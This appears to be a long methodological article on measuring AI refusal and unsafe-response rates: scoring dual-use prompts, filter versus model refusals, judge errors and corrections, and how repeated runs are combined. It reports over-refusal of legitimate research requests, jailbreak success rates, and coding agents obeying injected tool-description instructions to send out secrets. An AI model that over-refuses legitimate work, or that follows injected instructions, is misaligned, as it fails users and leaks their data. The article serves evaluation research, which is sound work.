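A good model would not necessarily refuse the dual-use prompts, because they keep a legitimate research context. A protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, for example, could be the start of an antidote. Weidener and colleagues accept that they can't tell justified refusals from over-refusals here with their data, and that experts would have to judge each prompt. Even so, their main version of J counts every dual-use refusal as a success.

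The should-refuse set is a better standard in this respect. Its 15 prompts explicitly ask for help in making something more harmful and give no medical or defensive purpose. Replacing the dual-use prompts with this set moves Gemini 3.1 Pro from eighth place to second, because Gemini refuses the plainly malicious requests but helps with most of the dual-use ones.

Grok stays first on both versions, but it would drop to fifth if all 141 main prompts counted as legitimate research. J would then be the should-refuse rate minus the overall refusal rate, giving 0.88 for Gemini and 0.54 for Grok. The right scoring is probably somewhere in between, since some of the dual-use prompts may deserve a refusal.

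A smaller problem is that the two sets were scored differently. For the should-refuse set, Weidener and colleagues replaced the council with a program that looks for refusal phrases in the first 600 characters. On 150 cases from the main benchmark, the program agreed with the council 97.3% of the time, and all four disagreements were hedged refusals that it missed. This could partly explain why GPT-5.4 Mini refused 42.1% of dual-use prompts but only 10.7% of the more blatant ones, since about a third of its dual-use refusals were indirect. But it directly refused 27.2% of dual-use prompts, so the change of scorer probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

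Lists of supposedly harmful prompts often contain harmless ones. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reviewed an older list of 160 prompts and found harmless requests, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering the list's ten prompts about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly allowed in two. A model may therefore get a high "unsafe" rate on such a list just because it helps with harmless requests.

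### Partial answers and clarifying questions

A score that records only whether a model refused makes Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax M2.7 look similar on the dual-use prompts, with strict refusal rates of 17.0% and 14.0%. But MiniMax fully answered 64.7% of the prompts and Gemini only 16.2%, because Gemini gave a partial answer 64.3% of the time.

Nine of the 18 frontier models in *RefusalBench* refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and partly answered at least a tenth of them. Weidener and colleagues did not analyse how useful the partial answers would be to somebody planning harm. They note that such an answer could be a full protocol with a disclaimer or a pointer to harmless related information. Without that analysis, it is unclear whether Gemini's partial answers are any safer than full ones.

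People also find partial answers hard to classify. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters labelled 240 replies as safe, harmful or ambiguous. After they settled their disagreements, only 132 replies were clearly safe or harmful. The sample deliberately included many replies on which automatic judges disagreed, so ambiguity is rarer in ordinary data. Even among the 132 clear replies, GPT-4o as judge matched the human label on only 103.

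Clarifying questions cause a similar problem because standard scoring often counts them as refusals, as Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) point out in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. A model that asks what the user wants the information for can look more restrictive than one that answers. Evaluators can fix this by giving partial answers and clarifying questions their own labels and deciding, before seeing the results, how each will count.

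### When a filter does the refusing

In *RefusalBench*, Anthropic's models refused 43.8% of the benign prompts and all of the dual-use prompts, while other developers' models refused 12.9% and 25.2%, respectively. After adjustment for task and risk tier, the odds of refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models, though the margin of error depends heavily on how one treats the models. Weidener and colleagues interpret this as an effect of the access path, meaning everything between the user and the reply, including filters, and not of the model weights alone.

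They point out that 2,218 of Anthropic's 2,223 strict refusals carry the same reason code, "safety policy". This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scoring rules automatically give that code to any reply blocked by a filter, without showing the reply to the judges. If most refusals were blocks, the rules alone would produce a high share.

The blocks themselves are better evidence, since every Anthropic refusal on the should-refuse set came back as filtered content. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes such a mechanism, in which separate classifiers step in and the API returns "refusal" as the reason for stopping. The company's help page *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* warns that these filters sometimes block legitimate requests.

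Comparing Opus 4.7's 100% with Grok's 82% may therefore mean comparing a filter with a model. The comparison still works for a biologist choosing an API, who gets no answer whether the filter or the model refuses. But it doesn't show that Claude's training made it more cautious than Grok. Showing that would require testing Claude without the filter.

Testers of newer Claude models also have to check which model replied, because Fable passes flagged questions to Opus. Anthropic expects this to happen to a large fraction of dual-use biology queries, so running the *RefusalBench* prompts through the Fable app could produce a score that mostly reflects Opus's behaviour. Testers can't always see the switch. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that it first made one set of Fable 5 safeguards invisible to users, which it called "the wrong tradeoff" when it changed this in June.

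### System prompts and a faulty judge

To see how much the system prompt mattered, Weidener and colleagues reran 36 of the prompts on five models under four other conditions. Three of them appear here, with the strict refusal rate over all tiers:

| Model | No system prompt | User described as an approved researcher | Told to refuse when in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
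| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 87.2% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.0% | 4.4% | 31.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.6% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.7% |

One instruction in the system prompt took Nova Pro from never refusing to refusing more often than Sonnet. The Claude models' refusal rates barely changed, which fits the idea that a filter produces most of their refusals regardless of the system prompt.

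A labelling fault nearly reversed the DeepSeek R1 result. Some of the original judges were unavailable for this experiment, and one of the replacements, Writer's Palmyra X5, labelled 58% of the replies it saw as non-responsive, including long technical answers. The council's tie-break gave that label extra weight because it treated non-response as the strictest class. With non-responses counted as refusals, R1 refused 93.3% of the time with no system prompt and 77.2% when told to refuse if in doubt, which wrongly suggested that the instruction had made it more permissive. Weidener and colleagues read some of the replies, found the fault and excluded non-responses. The fault barely affected the Claude results because most of Claude's refusals never reached the judges.

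A stricter system prompt may make a model refuse more without making it any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth used signal detection theory to estimate a model's ability to tell the requests apart separately from its readiness to refuse. They gave 13 models eight kinds of system prompt. All 13 refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusal than under prompts that stressed answering, while the effects on their ability to tell the requests apart were smaller and less consistent.

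The evidence for the frontier models is limited because this analysis tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each, and the open-weight models on 850. The main judge, Llama-3.1-8B, was also one of the models tested.

J depends on both how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones and how readily it refuses. Suppose a model refuses 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones, so its J is 0.68. Under the standard signal detection model, a stricter prompt could raise those rates to 98% and 50% without changing the model's ability to tell the requests apart, and J would fall to 0.48. Comparing J between models is fair only if they are tested under the same system prompt, and it is safer to repeat the comparison under several.

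### Models added later

The judges often change when a benchmark adds models. Weidener and colleagues added Nemotron 3 Super after the main run. NVIDIA makes both that model and one of the three original judges, so they used a two-judge council to grade it, and only one of those judges came from the original council.

The live leaderboard, Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*, used a changed council of judges to score Claude Opus 4.8, MiniMax M3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, because by 29 May 2026 two of the original judges were no longer accessible in the same form. The site marks these entries with an asterisk and a warning. It also ranks models by the should-refuse version of J and calls this the paper's headline metric, although the paper's main analyses use the dual-use version. Gemini therefore scores 0.92 on the site but 0.13 in those analyses.

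Opus 4.8 refused 57% of the benign prompts, down from 77% for Opus 4.7. If most refusals still came from filters, the new judges probably don't explain the drop, though the filter could have changed as well as the model. The judges' effect is harder to rule out for MiniMax, where M3 refused 21% of benign prompts and M2.7 only 6%. A stricter council could account for some of that rise. Running the new judges on M2.7's stored replies would show how much, without needing new answers from the model.

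### How judge errors change a rate

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for how a judge's errors distort the measured unsafe rate. They write about jailbreaks, prompts built to get round a model's safety training, but the formula applies to any unsafe rate that depends on a judge. It uses the judge's true positive rate (TPR), the share of truly unsafe replies it marks unsafe, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of safe replies it wrongly marks unsafe.

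The replies marked unsafe come from two places. Truly unsafe replies make up a share of the total equal to the true rate, and the judge catches a fraction TPR of them. Safe replies make up the rest, and the judge wrongly flags a fraction FPR of those. Adding the two gives the expected result:

measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

In their example, two systems both give unsafe replies exactly half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. Those figures imply the following counts in every 100 replies:

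| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR and FPR of the judge | 0.76 and 0.16 | 0.90 and 0.30 |
| Unsafe replies caught, of 50 | 38 | 45 |
| Safe replies wrongly flagged, of 50 | 8 | 15 |
| Measured unsafe rate | 46% | 60% |
| Judge's errors in total | 20 | 20 |

The judge is 80% accurate on both systems, with 20 errors on each, but it mostly misses harm on A and mostly raises false alarms on B. Reporting only the accuracy would hide this difference.

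Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which the attack success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a ChatGPT judge, reversing the order. According to the same study, its judges often labelled one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as harmful, an error they rarely made on other models.

If the judge's error rates are known, the formula can run in reverse. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the correction, which in the present terms is:

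true rate = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For System A this is (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60 = 0.50, and for System B (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 = 0.50. The error rates have to come from replies that people have labelled, which is expensive. Measuring them on one model and reusing them for another saves money but can distort the comparison. Using A's error rates for B gives (0.60 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60 = 0.73, so the "corrected" gap would be 23 points, larger than the uncorrected gap of 14.

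Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that borrowed error rates can reverse a comparison. The correction divides by TPR − FPR, the judge's Youden's J, so a small J magnifies any mismatch in those rates. On biology questions from a knowledge test, one judge had a J of 0.09 on Gemma 3 12B's answers and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5 7B's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. These were factual questions with an answer key, so the size of the effect may differ for safety. But there is little reason to expect safety judges to be steadier. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that these judges do only slightly better than chance on average when scoring replies to adversarial prompts.

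### More refusals and more unsafe replies

Models can rank differently by refusal rate than by unsafe rate, even when the labels are careful. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents C-SafeQA, a Chinese benchmark published in September. It has 538 plain queries about risky subjects and 8,877 versions of them disguised by methods such as role-play, encoding and acrostics (texts whose first characters spell out a hidden message). Four open-weight models each answered all 9,415 queries once.

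| Model | Refusal rate | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 53.05% | 11.06% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 51.30% | 12.91% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 31.72% | 28.43% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 11.90% | 23.63% |

Kimi refused almost three times as often as DeepSeek but still gave unsafe replies more often. This is possible because a model can reply safely without refusing, for instance by correcting a false premise. About 76% of DeepSeek's replies were safe, and most of those contained no refusal. Kimi refused more of the plain queries and had a lower unsafe rate on them (1.86% against DeepSeek's 3.35%), but it gave unsafe replies to more of the disguised ones.

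Three strong models produced the reference labels, Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the cases where they disagreed, and human experts checked samples. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was one of the three, so the labels may favour the older DeepSeek model, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro couldn't decide a label alone. "Unsafe" here also means a breach of one company's internal policy, under which faithfully translating a sentence that glamorises smoking is unsafe.

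Yang and colleagues then tested seven automatic judges on the replies to disguised queries. WildGuard caught only 23% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 3% of the safe ones. YuFeng-XGuard caught 64% and wrongly flagged 12%. PolyGuard caught 43% but wrongly flagged 69%. The judge-error formula shows what each would have reported for Kimi and Qwen, assuming that its error rates were the same for both models:

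| Judge | Kimi-K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference labels | 30.1% | 11.7% | 18.4 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 27.8% | 18.4% | 9.4 |
| WildGuard | 9.1% | 5.5% | 3.7 |
| PolyGuard | 61.3% | 65.9% | −4.7 |

So even a judge that scores every model the same way can hide most of the difference between models, and a judge that flags safe replies more often than unsafe ones reverses their ranking. The errors also depend on the attack. When the model had to generate an acrostic, none of the seven judges caught more than 14% of the unsafe replies. A model that fails mostly on attacks of that kind would look much safer than it is.

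### What goes into the denominator

A rate also depends on which runs the tester includes in the denominator. In C-SafeQA, MiniMax's safe-refusal rate is 52.24%, higher than its overall refusal rate of 51.30%. Safe refusals are a subset of all refusals, but their rate is higher because Yang and colleagues exclude disputed replies when calculating it, whereas they calculate the overall refusal rate from all replies.

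**Dropped runs.** *RefusalBench* lost six of 13,395 runs to timeouts, too few to matter. Exclusions are more likely to distort results when they are concentrated in a few conditions. C-SafeQA leaves 465 disputed replies out of its unsafe rates, and 365 of them come from two of the 21 disguises, both involving encoded text. For the disguise that asks for encoded output, the unsafe rate is 9.7% without the disputed replies. It would be 8.7% if they were all counted as safe and 18.7% if they were all counted as unsafe. Empty replies also need a scoring rule. Yang and colleagues count them as safe, which is harmless for three replies but would make a model that often crashed look safer than it is.

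In the over-refusal suite from the study of door-in-the-face requests, the filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts to Claude Opus 5 and the model declined another 6.2%. The over-refusal rate is 23.6% if blocks count as refusals, or 7.5% (6.2 out of the remaining 82.6) if the tester discards the blocked prompts. The higher rate describes the product, including its filter, while the lower one covers only the model's responses to prompts that the filter let through. Those prompts are probably milder, so the lower rate isn't a fair estimate of how the model would do without a filter.

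In tests of agents, a model may get the chance to do harm only after completing several steps, so weaker models may get fewer chances. Suppose one model reaches that point in 90 of 100 scenarios and does harm in 18, while a weaker model reaches it in 20 and does harm in 10. The stronger model does harm in more of all the scenarios (18% against 10%) but in far fewer of those where it had the chance (20% against 50%). The per-scenario rate is the right one for estimating how much harm to expect from the models as they are now. The rate per opportunity is a better guide to what the weaker model might do once it becomes more capable, though the 20 scenarios it reached may not be typical.

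**Rates conditional on an earlier refusal.** Some studies measure how often a model gives in when the user asks again after a refusal. This rate should be reported alongside the share of all requests the model ended up helping with. Suppose one model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and gives in on 18 of them at the second attempt, while another refuses 10 and gives in on 4. The difference between their rates of giving in, 20% and 40%, looks modest, but the first model has helped with 28 of the 100 requests by the end and the second with 94. A more cautious model could even show the higher rate of giving in, because it had refused borderline requests that were easy to reconsider.

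### Checks to run on each model

The most useful check is to have people label a sample of each model's replies without knowing which model wrote them. Good models rarely give unsafe replies, so a random sample may contain almost none. It is better to sample flagged and passed replies separately, then weight the results by each group's share of all replies. Suppose the judge flags 10% of replies and people agree with 80% of those flags. Then 8% of all replies are both flagged and unsafe. If people also find that 2% of the passed replies are unsafe, that adds 1.8%. The true unsafe rate is then about 9.8%, and the judge's TPR, the share of unsafe replies it catches, is 8 ÷ 9.8, or 82%. For a model with an unsafe rate near zero, the tester can read every flagged reply, since most of them may be false alarms.

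The full set of checks, for every model in the comparison:

1. Log the model that answered, the stated reason for stopping and any filter block on every run.
2. Account for every planned run as a full answer, partial answer, clarifying question, refusal, block, empty reply or failure, and publish the counts.
3. Estimate the judge's TPR and FPR from that model's own replies, and report them along with the number of human labels behind them.
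4. Correct the rate only with that model's own error rates. If TPR − FPR is close to zero, replace the judge.
5. Rescore the replies with a second judge from a developer that has no model in the comparison, and see whether the order of the models holds.
6. Recalculate the rate with partial, disputed and blocked replies counted each way.
7. Run matched harmless prompts under the same system prompt, and report the refusal rate on them beside the unsafe rate.
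8. Whenever the judges change, rescore stored replies from at least one earlier model before adding a new one to the table.

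## Combining repeated runs of one model

A model can refuse a request on one run and help with it on the next, so verdicts can vary even with a perfect judge. Many testers therefore run each request several times and need a rule for combining the verdicts into one rate. The choice of rule alone can change which of two models looks safer.

### Four rules

Suppose a benchmark has n items and the tester runs a model k times on each. Let c be the number of those k runs in which the model acts unsafely on a given item. Two invented models show how much the rule matters. Model X is unsafe every time on 20% of the items and never on the rest. Model Y is unsafe 5% of the time on every item. With ten runs per item, the expected results are:

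| Rule | Formula | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over runs | sum of c over all items ÷ (n × k) | 20% | 5% |
| Majority vote | share of items with c > k ÷ 2 | 20% | about 0% |
| Any-of-k | share of items with c ≥ 1 | 20% | 40% |
| All-k-safe | share of items with c = 0 | 80% | 60% |

By the mean, X is four times as unsafe as Y. By the any-of-10 rate, Y is twice as unsafe as X.

The ranking reverses because the two models' failures are spread differently across items. If an item has a probability p of producing an unsafe run, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe run in k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. X gives the same result each time an item is repeated, so its any-of-k rate stays at 20% for any k. Y's rate is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 18.5% for four runs and 22.6% for five. Adding a fifth run therefore changes the safer-ranked model from Y to X.

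The all-k-safe rate is 100% minus the any-of-k rate, so the two always rank models the same way. The all-k-safe rate is easy to confuse with the share of items on which *at least one* run is safe, which is much more lenient and can rank models differently.

### The question behind each rule

The mean estimates how much harm to expect when people ask once. A company that expects a million requests like the test items can estimate the number of harmful results by multiplying a million by the mean rate. Most benchmarks use the mean by default because a single run per item is enough to estimate it. It is the only one of the four rates whose expected value doesn't depend on k.

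A majority vote records what the model usually does with an item. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) uses the majority label as the standard for judging single runs and recommends voting over several replies when the stakes are high. This suits a product that takes such a vote before it acts. For other products, the rule hides too much unsafe behaviour, since an item with two unsafe runs out of five counts as safe. Under this rule, Model Y gets a nearly perfect score even though it does harm on one request in twenty.

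The any-of-k rate is relevant when a user can retry a prompt. Larsen took the combinations of prompt and model in which the model complied at least once in 20 runs, and calculated how many tries a persistent user would need. The median was two, and 69% would take five or fewer. These were only 454 of the 3,504 combinations, though, and the finding doesn't apply to the other 87%, in which the model never complied in 20 runs.

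Sending the same prompt k times probably understates what a determined person could do, because people reword their requests after a refusal. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as agents in long conversations with a simulated user. Letting the simulated user see the agent's replies and adapt to them raised the share of unsafe outcomes from 11% to 22% for GPT-4o and from 1% to 4% for Claude Opus 4.6.

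All-k-safe is for work in which one mistake can't be undone. Li, Luu and colleagues (2026) argue for it in *BARC-Bench*, where they call it "safety pass^k". They give agents ordinary office tasks, such as scheduling a meeting about an employee's departure before the news is public. If an agent puts the reason in a shared calendar, safe behaviour in other attempts doesn't undo the leak, so they count a task as safe only if all five attempts are safe. They state that this rate isn't the likelihood of an unsafe action.

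The choice of five runs is arbitrary. If a model has a 1% chance of responding unsafely to an item on each run, it has a 95% chance of responding safely on all of five runs but only a 13% chance on all of 200. An assistant that does the same kind of task every day for a year could look reliable by the five-run standard and still be almost certain to respond unsafely at least once.

### When the number of attempts differs

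Two any-of-k rates are comparable only if k is the same. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that broke this rule, in which one method of getting round a model's safety training scored 89% and an older method scored 31%. The 89% was the share of prompts for which the best of 392 responses, as chosen by a scoring model, counted as a success, while the 31% came from a single response per prompt.

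A prompt with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts (1 − 0.99^392 = 0.98). The extra attempts could therefore account for much of the gap. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. The newer method may still be better, but these two numbers aren't enough to tell.

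A follow-up experiment tested how much the number of attempts mattered. Two Llama 2 chat models answered each of 100 prompts 49 times under each of 49 sampling settings. The single-attempt success rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature.

The spread of success rates across prompts changed in a way the average did not show. At higher temperatures, success became less likely on many prompts, but more prompts moved from practically no chance of success to a small one. A small chance per attempt is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 attempts.

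Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a high temperature, with no attack. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In an earlier study of the same list, the best attack scored 88% with about 50 attempts, and most of the others scored below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges, and the list includes the harmless questions about dating apps mentioned earlier. Even so, there is little evidence that an attack helps if it does no better than repeating the plain request.

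If the run-level data survive, a tester can bring two studies to the same number of attempts. Suppose an item has c unsafe runs out of k, and the other study made only r attempts. The chance that r runs drawn at random from the k include an unsafe one is:

1 − C(k − c, r) ÷ C(k, r)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. An item with one unsafe run out of four contributes 0.25 when r = 1, 0.5 when r = 2, 0.75 when r = 3 and 1 when r = 4. Averaging these contributions over all items gives the any-of-r rate. The formula only works when r is no larger than the number of runs collected, so it can't estimate a forty-run rate from four runs.

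Readers can't calculate all four rates from a published total. The simplest remedy is to publish how many items had zero, one, two and so on up to k unsafe runs, which is enough to calculate them all.

### Results from repeated runs

*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) publishes those counts. It tested 11 models as coding agents on 212 tasks, each containing a trap, such as an instruction in a tool description to send secret settings along with a routine query. The models ran in five harnesses (programs that give a model its tools and manage its work), in 51 combinations of model and harness. Each combination ran every task four times. A script, rather than a judge model, checked for actual damage, such as a secret arriving at a server.

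Each task also has a harmless twin to check that the agent can do the work. Feng and colleagues score a task only if the same model and harness completed its twin in all four runs. They keep that set of tasks fixed when they vary the number of runs, so a change in the rate can't come from a change in the denominator.

Over all combinations, the unsafe rate was 46.0% with one run, 51.0% with two, 53.4% with three and 55.0% with four. Some individual models:

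| Model | One run | Any of four | Unsafe in one to three runs | Unsafe in all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 16.6% | 25.0% | 15.6% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.1% | 25.4% | 12.0% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.0% | 59.6% | 16.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 59.0% | 73.8% | 29.7% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.9% | 67.4% | 15.2% | 52.1% |

If every task had carried the same 46% risk, the four-run rate would have been about 91%. The actual rate was 55% because, on most tasks, a given model and harness either always fell into the trap or never did. The agents were therefore closer to Model X than to Model Y.

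GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.7-Max change places when four runs are counted instead of one. They are practically level with one run, but Qwen's share of tasks that went wrong in at least one of four runs is 6 points higher, because it has twice the share of tasks that went wrong only some of the time. The models ran in different sets of harnesses, which could distort the overall figures, but Qwen also had the higher four-run rate in each of the four harnesses that both used, by 3 to 12 points. On these figures, a company whose agent repeats the same risky job has a reason to prefer GPT-5.5, while one whose agent does each job once has little reason to prefer either model.

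Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with 110 office tasks. GPT-6 Astra was safe on every attempt in 72.7% of the tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 in 37.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 23.6% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 9.1%. When one safe attempt out of five is enough, Gemini gets 46.4% and DeepSeek 51.8%, which reverses their order. Turning the percentages back into tasks shows why:

| Model | Safe in all five attempts | Mixed | Unsafe in all five |
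|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26 | 25 | 59 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10 | 47 | 53 |

DeepSeek is far less consistent than Gemini. It leads by only six tasks under the lenient rule, which could easily be chance, whereas Gemini leads by 16 under the strict rule. Either model could have the lower mean rate. Depending on how the mixed tasks split, Gemini's is between 58% and 72% and DeepSeek's is between 57% and 82%.

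Li and colleagues kept only tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol usually failed, so the absolute numbers in *BARC-Bench* shouldn't be read as failure rates for ordinary office work. Counting a task as failed if any attempt is flagged also magnifies judge error. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of safe attempts would fail almost 10% of tasks on which all five attempts were safe.

Repeated runs also raised the failure rate of every model in *BLINDSPOT*. The share of test configurations with at least one failure rose from 3% with one run to 8% with five for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 23% to 42% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o had the higher rate in both cases. The gap between the two models grew from 20 percentage points to 34, but the ratio of their rates fell from about eight to about five.

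A model's overall unsafe rate can be very steady across repetitions even when verdicts on single tasks change. Feng and colleagues calculated every model's unsafe rate in each of four repetitions. The standard deviation for each model was between 0.4 and 1.2 percentage points, even though about 18% of the task-and-harness combinations gave mixed results. Tasks that turned unsafe in one repetition roughly balanced those that turned safe.

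Single-run benchmarks can therefore detect large differences in the mean rate. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine pairings of agent program and model on 155 cases in which the user's request was harmless but the files supplied with the task were not. Its main results use one run per case. If its verdicts vary between runs about as much as those in *V3AST-Bench*, a rerun would typically change each pairing's rate by about 2 points.

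Claude Code with Opus 4.6 took the unsafe action in 15.5% of cases and the next-best pairing in 33.5%, a gap that reruns would be very unlikely to close. The two highest rates were 50.3% for Codex with GLM-5.1 and 49.7% for Kimi Code CLI with Kimi-K2.5, a difference of one case, which is too small to call either pairing the worst. Each case was run only once, so these figures can't be used to calculate an any-of-k rate or to show which agent would be safest under repeated exposure.

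### How often a verdict changes

Larsen measured the instability of single verdicts directly. Four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 876 harmful prompts at four temperatures, five times per temperature. A judge model labelled every reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, the table shows how often a given number of runs produced the same label as the majority of all five:

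| Runs used | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| Three | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |

At temperature 1.0, a single run would mislabel about 85 of the 876 prompts. These figures somewhat understate the error, because the runs being tested are among the five used to set the standard. To find a model's usual response, Larsen suggests one run at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at high ones. But three runs are far too few to find a failure that happens once in a hundred runs.

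The instability was concentrated in certain subjects. Among prompts asking for copyrighted text, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed, while none of the 15 prompts about self-harm were unstable. Models' responses seem to vary most when it is debatable whether the request is harmful. A benchmark with many borderline items will therefore give less repeatable results than one of clearly harmful requests for the same model.

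The amount of variation between runs also depends on how replies are labelled. On average, 24.9% of prompts got more than one label across the 20 runs. This falls to 17.8% if partial help counts as compliance and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal. Some of the remaining changes came from the judge, which occasionally gave different labels to identical replies.

Repeated runs of one model can differ even at temperature 0 (greedy decoding), where the model always picks the most likely next word and so should give the same answer each time. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated runs at this setting on open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using plain prompts and prompts disguised with lookalike characters. Only 12 to 58% of the replies were identical word for word, and between 1.0% and 4.3% of the refusal verdicts changed.

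Zhang and colleagues trace this to how the hardware processes several prompts at once. The mix of prompts in a batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and the resulting tiny rounding differences can change which word the model picks. Once one word differs, the rest of the reply can also differ.

Most of those flips cancelled out in the totals. In the repeats that Zhang and colleagues list for one family of models, the refusal rate on harmful prompts moved by no more than 2 points. For the gap between refusals of harmful and harmless prompts, their supplement puts the largest movement at 1 point, but the main paper gives a range of 1 to 6 points. With 100 prompts of each kind, it is safer to assume that the gap can move by up to 6 points.

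Both studies used small models that the researchers ran themselves. Users of commercial models often can't fix the temperature, and Feng and colleagues left it at the provider's default for the GPT models and Opus 4.8. Flip rates for such models may be higher or lower than Larsen's. A tester can find out by running just a few dozen items five times each.

### Why 100 items run ten times are not 1,000 observations

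A tester who runs 100 items ten times each gets 1,000 verdicts. Using 1,000 as the sample size in the margin-of-error formula would be right for Model Y, whose runs are all independent tries at the same 5% risk. It would be badly wrong for Model X, which gives the same verdict on all ten runs of an item, so 900 of its verdicts are copies and its sample size is effectively 100.

Real models fall between Model X and Model Y. We measure where with ρ (rho), the correlation between two runs of the same item, which is 1 for Model X and 0 for Model Y. To derive the effect of ρ on the margin of error, let m be the number of runs per item and σ² the variance of a single verdict, which is p(1 − p) for an unsafe rate p.

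1. The sum of the m verdicts on one item has a variance made up of m terms of σ², one per run, and m(m − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of runs.
2. Dividing the sum by m gives the item's average, and divides the variance by m². The result is σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ] ÷ m.
3. Averaging over n independent items divides the variance by n, which gives σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ] ÷ (nm).
4. If all nm verdicts were independent, the variance would be σ² ÷ (nm).

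Correlation between runs of the same item multiplies the variance of the mean verdict by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per item and ρ is the correlation. This factor is called the design effect. Dividing the number of verdicts by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent verdicts that would be equally informative. With 100 items, m = 10 and ρ = 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2, so the 1,000 verdicts are equivalent to about 122 independent ones. The nine extra runs of each item add about as much information about the mean as running 22 new items once each.

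A correlation of 0.8 between runs of the same task is realistic. In the data from Feng and colleagues, GPT-5.5 was unsafe in 59.9% of runs, and two runs of the same task were both unsafe 55.7% of the time. That figure would be 35.9% (0.599²) if the runs were independent and 59.9% if they always had the same result. The correlation ρ is therefore (55.7 − 35.9) ÷ (59.9 − 35.9), or about 0.83. The same calculation for all 11 models gives values from 0.55 for Qwen3.5-4B to 0.87 for Opus 4.6, with a median of 0.74.

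The same 1,000 runs go much further when the tester spreads them over more items. With ρ = 0.8:

| Items × runs | Design effect | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 10 | 8.2 | 122 |
| 250 × 4 | 3.4 | 294 |
| 500 × 2 | 1.8 | 556 |
| 1,000 × 1 | 1.0 | 1,000 |

With 100 items, the effective sample size can't exceed 125 (100 ÷ 0.8), however many runs are added. Adding new items therefore improves the precision of the mean much more than adding runs. Repeated runs are still needed to estimate ρ and the any-of-k and all-k-safe rates.

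Items can also be near-copies of one another. Of the 110 tasks in *BARC-Bench*, people wrote 63, and a set of models produced the other 47 by varying those. Li and colleagues warn that two tasks may test the same decision in different situations, so the effective sample size is probably below 110 even before considering repeated runs. Similarly, the 9,697 scored combinations of task, model and harness in *V3AST-Bench* all come from 212 tasks.

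### These items, or items like them

Whether the design effect applies depends on the claim. The distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy in NIST's report AI 800-3 holds for unsafe rates too, and the variance derived above splits neatly along it:

variance = (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ (nm) + ρσ² ÷ n

The first term is run-to-run noise, which shrinks as the tester adds runs. The second comes from differences between items and shrinks only as the tester adds items. A claim about similar items has to include both terms, but a claim about these particular items can leave out the second, because the items are fixed.

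Take 100 items with ten runs each, an unsafe rate of 20% and ρ = 0.8. The 95% margins of error are:

| Treatment of the data | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Claim about these 100 items | ±1.1 points |
| 1,000 independent verdicts | ±2.5 points |
| Claim about similar items | ±7.1 points |

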